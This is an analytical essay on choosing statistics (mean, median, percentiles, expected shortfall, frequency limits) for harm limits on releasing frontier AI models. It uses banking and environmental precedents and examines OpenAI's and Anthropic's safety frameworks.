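Percentiles ignore how severe the harm gets beyond the chosen point, so a developer can split a risk that would fail a joint assessment into parts that pass separately. Suppose two models each have an independent 4% chance of causing a million deaths and a 96% chance of causing no deaths. The 95th percentile is zero for each model. But the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 7.8%, so the 95th percentile for the pair is a million deaths.

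A high percentile can also be less cautious than the mean. In a lognormal distribution with standard deviation s on the log scale, the percentile z standard deviations above the median equals the median times exp(zs), and the mean equals the median times exp(s²/2). The mean is therefore larger when s is above 2z. For the 95th percentile, that threshold is s = 3.29, where the top of the 90% interval is about 50,000 times the bottom. For the 90th percentile, it is s = 2.56, where the ratio is about 4,600.

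The next table keeps the mean at 57,000 deaths a year and changes only the width of the distribution.

| Log standard deviation s | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.68 | 14,000 | 222,000 |
| 3 | 640 | 89,000 |
| 4 | 19 | 14,000 |

In the last row, the analysts know almost nothing about the risk, and the release meets a limit of 25,000 on the 95th percentile even though its mean is more than 50,000. Few analysts would publish an estimate that wide, but less uncertainty can have the same effect. If a release has a 4% chance of causing a million expected deaths a year and is otherwise harmless, its mean is 40,000 and its 95th percentile is zero.

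### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average harm within the worst stated percentage of cases. If q is that percentage, written as a fraction, and z marks where the worst cases begin, the formula for a lognormal is

expected shortfall = mean × Φ(s − z) / q.

In the worked distribution, the mean is 57,400 deaths a year, and the worst 5% of cases contribute 51.4% of it (the tail share), or about 29,500. Dividing that contribution by 0.05 gives the tail average, about 590,000 deaths a year.

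Expected shortfall can't be lower than the mean, or than the percentile at which the worst cases begin. In the table above, it would rise from 298,000 in the first row to 1.14 million in the last. It also discourages splitting a risk into parts, because the figure for the whole never exceeds the sum of the figures for the parts. For the two models with a 4% chance of disaster, the worst 5% of cases average 800,000 deaths for each and about 1.03 million for the pair. A regulator could divide an overall limit between the two models, and if each stayed within its share, the pair would stay within the limit.

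The limit would need to change with the statistic. Applying the developer's limit of 25,000 to expected shortfall, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, would make the rule about ten times stricter for the worked distribution. A limit of 25,000 on the mean already keeps expected shortfall at or below 500,000, because 5% of 500,000 is 25,000. An additional limit on expected shortfall would therefore matter only if it were below 500,000.

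On its own, expected shortfall measures only the worst 5% of cases. Two releases could both average 590,000 deaths a year in those cases, while in the other 95% one is harmless and the other kills 200,000 people a year. Their mean annual deaths would be 29,500 and 219,500.

The tail average is also very sensitive to the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. The rows below use the same tails as the earlier comparison of means, so the 95th percentile is 222,000 in every row.

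| Shape above 222,000 deaths a year | Chance of more than 1 million | Mean | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worse outcome counts as 222,000 | None | 39,000 | 222,000 |
| Lognormal | 0.55% | 57,000 | 590,000 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1, capped at 8 billion | 0.96% | 111,000 | 1.7 million |
| Pareto, exponent 0.71, capped at 100 million | 1.7% | 230,000 | 4.0 million |
| Pareto, exponent 0.71, capped at 8 billion | 1.7% | 800,000 | 15.5 million |

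From the lognormal to the heaviest tail, the mean rises 14-fold and expected shortfall 26-fold. The chance of more than a million deaths only triples, and it doesn't depend on the cap. An exceedance limit set a little beyond the experts' percentiles can therefore detect a heavier tail without guesses about the most extreme outcomes.

### The Basel Committee's change of measure

Banks have to hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and other instruments they trade. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, used to base the amount on value at risk (VaR), a high percentile of losses over a set period. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. The second consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), confirmed the change.

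The committee's main reason was that VaR can't capture "tail risk", which it thought the old rules had encouraged banks to take on. Suppose a trader sells a kind of insurance that earns a little money on most days but has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion. The 99% VaR shows no loss, but the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases is about $200 million. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) adds that VaR isn't "coherent", a term for a set of properties that includes the protection against splitting.

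The committee replaced the 99th percentile with the average of the worst 2.5% of cases, which it considered roughly as strict. For a bell curve the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For the worked distribution they are 697,000 and 895,000 deaths a year, so the tail average is noticeably stricter when the tail is heavy. The committee also expected the tail average to be generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers.

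Critics objected that expected shortfall is hard to backtest, meaning to check against what later happened. Supervisors can test a 99% VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it, which should be two or three in 250 trading days. They can also score competing forecasts. If x is the forecast and y the actual loss, the score in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) is equivalent to

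(1 − α)(x − y) if x is at least y, and α(y − x) otherwise.

At α = 0.95, the score penalises underestimating a loss 19 times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount, and the forecast with the lowest average score is the 95th percentile. At α = 0.5, that forecast is the median, and with squared error it is the mean. According to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), Gneiting showed in 2011 that no such score exists for expected shortfall.

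Statisticians have found ways around this. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) shows that a score does exist for the two measures together. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, suggest testing four percentiles in place of expected shortfall, which they still consider a good measure. The substitution is less accurate for a very heavy tail. In the worked distribution, the 95th, 96.25th, 97.5th and 98.75th percentiles average about 371,000 deaths a year, well below the expected shortfall of 590,000.

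The committee uses both measures. Its current rules base capital on expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile but still require banks to backtest their bank-wide models with a 99% VaR. The 2013 paper kept a one-year 99.9% VaR for losses from borrower defaults, because expected shortfall at that level "might be too unstable" without an exact formula.

The backtesting objection matters much less for AI misuse. A bank gets a new result every trading day, whereas a developer would get one death toll a year and never observe the underlying rate, so it couldn't backtest a 95th percentile either. The exception for defaults is a closer parallel, since defaults are also rare and can be very costly. More simulations would reduce the instability that worried the committee, but a developer still wouldn't know which tail is correct.

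Practical experience with the Basel rules is also limited so far. The committee issued the new standard in 2016 and revised it in 2019, but US agencies were still proposing their version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* that the European Commission has adopted temporary adjustments that would apply for three years from January 2027. Banks calculate expected shortfall only for trading desks that use the banks' own models. Wilkes (2026) reports in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* that few desks are likely to use them.

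### Limiting the frequency of each size of event

The worked distribution doesn't distinguish one large disaster from many small ones. A mean of 57,000 deaths a year could come from a 5.7% yearly chance of a million deaths or a 0.057% chance of 100 million. A regulator who considers these different can set a maximum frequency for each size of event. An F/N diagram plots the frequency, F, of events that kill at least N people against N, and the limit is a line that the estimated curve must stay below. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators use limits with several pairs of likelihood and severity much more often than single pairs, at least for deaths.

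The simplest line requires an event ten times as large to be ten times as rare. If F × N is fixed at 1,700, an estimate that follows the line from 10,000 deaths up to 8 billion has a mean of

1,700 × [1 + ln(8 billion / 10,000)] ≈ 25,000 deaths a year.

Any estimate below this line therefore also meets the hypothetical developer's limit on the mean, as long as smaller events don't count towards that mean. The estimate in the next table uses the same inputs as the worked distribution, with a mean epidemic probability of 2.6% a year and a lognormal severity with a 90% interval of 100,000 to 10 million deaths.

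| Deaths in one epidemic | Highest permitted yearly chance | Estimated yearly chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | 17% | 2.6% | Pass |
| At least 100,000 | 1.7% | 2.5% | Fail |
| At least 1 million | 0.17% | 1.3% | Fail |
| At least 10 million | 0.017% | 0.13% | Fail |
| At least 100 million | 0.0017% | 0.0013% | Pass |

The release misses the limit by the most between 1 million and 10 million deaths, so the developer would gain most from measures that stop an outbreak from growing that large. Whether the release passes in the last row depends on the lognormal. If epidemics above 10 million deaths instead followed the Pareto tail that Marani and colleagues found for natural epidemics, the chance of at least 100 million deaths would be about 0.025%, and the release would fail there too. The result at 100,000 deaths depends on the statistic, since using the median epidemic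 chance of 1.05% would put the release below the limit.

A line that guarantees a limit on the mean can be far too strict for a risk concentrated at one size. A release with a 0.2% yearly chance of killing a million people, and no other risk, would fail at that size even though its mean is only 2,000 deaths a year. Regulators can soften this by drawing two lines. Koessler and colleagues describe industries where a risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and operators must reduce any risk above the lower one as far as is reasonably practicable.

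### An upper confidence limit on the mean

A company that accepts the mean in principle may still worry that it has estimated it badly. US environmental regulators have a method for this at sites contaminated with toxic waste. In guidance for the Superfund clean-up programme, EPA (1992) tells assessors to use a pollutant's average concentration, because most health limits refer to long-term average exposure.

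The guidance rejects the geometric mean, which equals the median for a lognormal distribution. In its example, a trespasser's exposure alternates between 1 unit and 0.01 units a day for eight days, for a total of 4.04 units. Multiplying the arithmetic mean of 0.505 by eight gives the correct total, but the geometric mean of 0.1 gives only 0.8 units.

Assessors have only a limited number of soil samples, so EPA has them use the 95% upper confidence limit of the mean. If they repeated the sampling many times, this figure would equal or exceed the true mean 95% of the time. For lognormal data it is

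exp[x̄ + s²/2 + sH/√(n − 1)],

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, n is the number of samples, and H comes from a published table. The first two terms give the ordinary lognormal mean, and the third adds a margin for error.

EPA applies the formula to 15 measurements of chromium in soil, ranging from 10 to 1,300 milligrams per kilogram. Their median is 110 and their average is 175, and the highest sample accounts for about half of the average. The formula gives an upper confidence limit of 502, while assessors who wrongly assumed a bell curve would get 325.

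The upper confidence limit of the mean is easy to confuse with the 95th percentile of the samples, but as evidence accumulates the limit moves towards the true mean, while the 95th percentile stays at the upper end of the distribution. A company subject to an upper confidence limit would therefore usually have a reason to pay for more research. The formula and the confidence level remain open to dispute. EPA later published an issue paper describing doubts about the formula when data are highly skewed, and the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Calculating the One-Sided 90% Upper Confidence Limit of the Mean* describes a 90% limit as common.

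An AI developer would have to be careful about what it counts as a sample. With 100,000 simulated values from the worked distribution, the upper confidence limit would be only about 2% above the mean, because it would account for simulation noise but not for the serious doubts about the inputs and the shape of the tail. For those doubts, the closest thing to a sample is a set of independent estimates by different teams, but EPA warns that fewer than ten samples give a poor estimate of a mean.

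If analysts can assign probabilities to the competing means, averaging them by those probabilities gives the expected harm. Using an upper limit instead adds a deliberate margin. The case for that margin is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw them.

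## Where does the statistic enter current release rules?

As of late 2026, AI companies still base most release decisions on what a model can do rather than on an estimate of deaths. OpenAI defines its thresholds without specifying a mean, median or percentile of harm. But the choice of statistic affects capability thresholds, because a company needs some idea of the likely harm to decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

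### Limits on the size of an outcome

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which models need stronger safeguards. The framework counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition describes the size of an outcome, not its probability. A 1% yearly chance of a million deaths is a risk of severe harm, but the 10,000 expected deaths a year are an average, not an actual outcome. Righetti's comparison of expected yearly costs with this definition gives a useful sense of scale, but it is an interpretation that OpenAI's text doesn't require.

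A more literal reading concerns the probability of an event of that size. Righetti's model includes only epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, so all of them qualify. With AI help, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is about 1.05% by the median and 2.6% by the mean. This reading removes uncertainty about severity from the comparison, but the mean is still about two and a half times the median because the rate remains uncertain.

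OpenAI doesn't state how high that probability may be. Its framework rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. An internal group of company leaders assesses the remaining risk and recommends what to do. Without a numerical limit, this group has to judge what counts as "meaningful" assistance and when safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk.

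OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower harm threshold, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The lower threshold wouldn't change Righetti's estimate, which leaves out attacks that kill fewer than 10,000 people, but it would affect an estimate that included them. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and allows for "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It doesn't specify how it summarises an uncertain probability or how large the margins are.

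OpenAI (2026) published this second framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It is OpenAI's public safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and a summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If OpenAI is right that the document meets the baseline requirements of both, a company can comply without naming a statistic. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and consider their "severity and probability". A regulator could argue that the probability of an event with an uncertain rate is the mean of the candidate rates, but the quoted words don't settle the point. The Act also uses the amount of computation in training to decide which models face the stricter duties, which requires no estimate of harm.

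Anthropic also describes its aim in words. Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February and clarified two passages in April without significantly changing the substance. The policy recommends industry-wide measures that would keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards. "Low" could refer to a mean or a median, but "reliably" suggests a confidence that neither provides, so the phrase fits a limit on a high percentile better. For example, the invented developer's release passes on the median with only a 64% chance that the true harm is within the limit.

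OpenAI's rules may soon become more specific. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. As of late November, OpenAI didn't appear to have published the new version.

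OpenAI was still working on rules for safety cases when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September. Safety cases are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case that included a harm estimate would have to state how the company summarised it.

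### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that used capabilities. The companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

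Koessler and colleagues propose starting from a limit on risk. The company or regulator then models how capabilities lead to harm, much as Righetti did for biological misuse, and sets the threshold at the capability where the estimated harm would exceed the limit. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether power plants need new safety requirements.

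To find the threshold, the company has to turn the calculation around. If additional harm is proportional to uplift, then

capability threshold = limit on additional harm / additional harm per point of uplift.

The harm per percentage point of uplift is uncertain, so the company must choose between its mean and its median. If the mean is four times the median, using the mean cuts the uplift allowed under a given harm limit to a quarter. In Righetti's scenario, ten percentage points of uplift add about 12,000 deaths a year using medians and 49,000 using means, or 1,200 and 4,900 per point. If the invented developer's limit of 25,000 applies to additional deaths, the capability threshold would be about 21 points with the median and 5 points with the mean. A model that gave amateurs the ten points in the scenario would be below the median-based threshold but above the mean-based one.

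This attributes all the extra deaths to laboratory uplift, although some of them come from Righetti's assumption that more people would try. Harm may also not be proportional to uplift. If better help makes more people willing to attempt an attack, harm could rise with the square of uplift. If a little help removes the main obstacle, harm could rise quickly at first and then more slowly, like a square root. The table holds the estimates at ten points fixed and changes only the relationship between uplift and harm.

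| How additional harm grows with uplift | Threshold from a limit on the median | Threshold from a limit on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root | 43 points | 2.6 points |
| In proportion | 21 points | 5.1 points |
| With the square | 14 points | 7.1 points |

The choice between mean and median matters less when harm rises steeply with capability, because a small change in uplift then changes harm a lot. It also matters less once the company has measured capability well. If the number of capable people were known exactly, the ratio of mean to median would fall to 2.6, and the release would reach a limit on the mean at 38% of the uplift at which it would reach the same limit on the median.

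A stricter threshold is harder to test. If 1% of amateurs succeed without AI, a laboratory trial needs fewer than 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 21-point uplift. It needs about 200 in each group to detect a 5-point uplift, more than twice the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues. A company that based its threshold on the mean might have to rely on cheaper tests that measure laboratory ability less directly.

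OpenAI already sets pass marks for its automated evaluations. It calls them "indicative thresholds", and they are scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Suppose uplift doubles with every ten points on a test scored out of 100. If OpenAI derived the pass mark from a limit on the mean instead of the median, the mark would fall by about 20 points, perhaps from 80 to 60. Even if OpenAI published the mark, people outside the company couldn't tell from it which statistic OpenAI had used.

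An outsider can work backwards from a capability threshold to estimate how much harm it permits. If a company treats a ten-point uplift as the limit, and Righetti's model is right, the company accepts up to 12,000 additional deaths a year using medians or 49,000 using means, though it may never have considered either figure.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds can also help a company treat different dangers consistently, because it can apply the same limit on expected deaths to biological misuse and cyberattacks. A limit on the mean does this, but a limit on the median may not. Suppose the company is less certain about biological misuse, so the mean is four times the median there, compared with 1.5 times for cyberattacks. A limit of 25,000 deaths a year on the median would then permit a mean of 100,000 from biological misuse but only 37,500 from cyberattacks.

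Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them, and would let a company keep its existing threshold if it has good reason to distrust an estimate. This exception is sensible while estimates are poor, but a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust a mean that depends on the tail. If it used the exception for high means and accepted low medians without question, the threshold would in effect follow the median.

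The level of the limit can matter far more than the statistic. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Those limits differ by a factor of 100,000, while the mean and median in the worked distribution differ by a factor of four. The researchers think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the level, since the public bears the harm.

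Some of these proposals have since begun to appear in company rules. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI says its cyberattack tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", although the tiers still describe what a model can do.

### Acting before a crossing is certain

Once a company has chosen a capability threshold, it has to decide how much evidence it needs that a model has crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it had not established that the model needed them. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model without these safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that was probably below a threshold, but close to it, could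 therefore still need the safeguards.

A "cannot rule out" decision depends on the upper part of a probability distribution over the model's capability, not over the number of deaths. If ruling out a crossing means being 95% sure that it hasn't happened, the company acts when the 95th percentile of its capability estimate reaches the threshold. If the company must instead be 95% sure that the model has crossed the threshold, it waits until the 5th percentile gets there.

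Suppose the developer's 90% interval for uplift runs from half to twice its central estimate. The table shows the central estimate at which the developer would act under the proportional thresholds of 21 and 5.1 points.

| Evidence needed before acting | Threshold from a limit on the median | Threshold from a limit on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 5% chance of a crossing | 10 points | 2.6 points |
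| A crossing is more likely than not | 21 points | 5.1 points |
| At least a 95% chance of a crossing | 42 points | 10 points |

A limit on the median with the cautious standard of evidence gives about the same result, ten points, as a limit on the mean with the demanding standard. (The last column counts some of the doubt about capability twice, because the mean already includes it.) A company could therefore adopt the mean and then cancel its effect by requiring near-certainty that a model has crossed the threshold. If uplift doubled every six months, moving from the top row to the bottom one would delay action by a year.

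The reasoning that supports the mean can also justify acting early. Suppose failing to protect a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Doing nothing then has the higher expected loss whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. Koessler and colleagues describe the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, and suggest a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

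OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026 with Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring of the model's actions. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that, after further evaluations, OpenAI believed the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, the new controls would have started 25 days later.

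The response in August was milder than the complete halt in development that the Preparedness Framework prescribes for a Critical model without suitable safeguards. Some training and testing continued under the strictest controls. A milder response makes sense when it is uncertain whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it means that "cannot rule out" and "has crossed" can have different consequences. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds computation equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors, and reports significant delays to research. The later finding supported the decision about Astra, but a single case can't show how often such alarms would be false.

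OpenAI's tests are better at ruling out a capability than at proving it. Suppose a dangerous model would score highly 99% of the time, a harmless model would do so 30% of the time, and the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. A low score would reduce that chance to about 0.2%, while a high score would raise it only to about 27%. After a high score, the company would act under the cautious standard but wait for more tests under a standard requiring positive evidence. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it doesn't say how low the probability must be to rule out a crossing.

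OpenAI also tries to measure close to the most that an attacker could get out of a model, and treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find better techniques. This also uses the upper part of a distribution, but for only one factor. In the worked distribution, setting the number of capable people at its 95th percentile and everything else at its median gives about 68,000 deaths a year, somewhat above the mean of 57,000. The two figures are close by coincidence, and two or three cautious inputs would put the estimate far above the mean. A company that uses cautious inputs should say so, since its estimate is no longer a mean or a median.

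### When other companies release similar models

A developer's marginal risk depends on what else is available. Suppose ten companies have released equally capable models, any one of which would be enough for an attacker, and the models together add 49,000 expected deaths a year. Withdrawing any single model would save nobody, because attackers would switch to another, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. If each company counts only the deaths its model added when it was released, the first reports 49,000 and the other nine report zero. If each instead compares its model with a world that has none of the ten, all ten report 49,000, and the sum of their reports overstates the total tenfold.

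The problem affects means and medians equally. A regulator could avoid it by setting a limit for all ten models together, but each company decides on its own release. Koessler and colleagues also warn about counting the models that competitors are expected to release. Any company could then justify a reckless release by predicting that its rivals would also release recklessly.

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for capability and a partly flexible one for safeguards. Its High biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so rival models released since then don't make a new model look less capable. But OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, provided the overall risk of severe harm doesn't meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective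 than the rival's.

Whether lower safeguards increase the overall risk depends on how attackers behave. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If attackers try both models, and their chances of success with each are independent, 50.5% of them succeed. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to stop only 60%, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but 70% of attackers would now succeed. The change would make no difference if everyone who failed with OpenAI's model could eventually get what they wanted from the rival's. The company needs to estimate which case is more likely, and that estimate will also have a mean and a median.

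### Warning levels below the threshold

A single threshold can leave a company too little time to prepare, so a second, lower one can act as a warning. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, they suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically stopping the release.

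The mean and median could mark two such levels. With the invented developer's limit of 25,000 additional deaths, a model would reach the lower level at an uplift of about 5 points, where the mean passes the limit, and the upper level at 21 points, where the median does. Between the two levels, the company would have to notify the regulator and look for the evidence most likely to narrow the estimate. The arrangement would still need a rule for models that remain between the levels after more research. Without one, the company could continue releasing them, and the limit would in effect apply only to the median.

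The right distance between a warning and a threshold depends on how quickly models improve. If uplift doubles every six months and new safeguards take nine months to build, the warning has to come at about 35% of the threshold. For a threshold of 5.1 points, that is an uplift of 1.8 points, which a trial would need roughly 900 people in each group to detect reliably. A warning that early would have to rely on automated tests or on forecasts of the next model's abilities.

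OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the previous version's "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its operations. It still commits the company to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which serves as a warning level without a number. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company described the safeguards and tests it was preparing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it becomes available outside the company. These reviews give the company earlier chances to stop, but their timing depends on the stage of development, not the level of risk.

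In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to compare between models than uplift but much less directly related to deaths. To derive a perplexity limit from a limit on harm, analysts would have to estimate how perplexity relates to uplift, and the extra uncertainty would widen the gap between the mean and the median. If it added 1 to the log variance of the worked distribution, the mean would rise from about four times the median to almost seven times.
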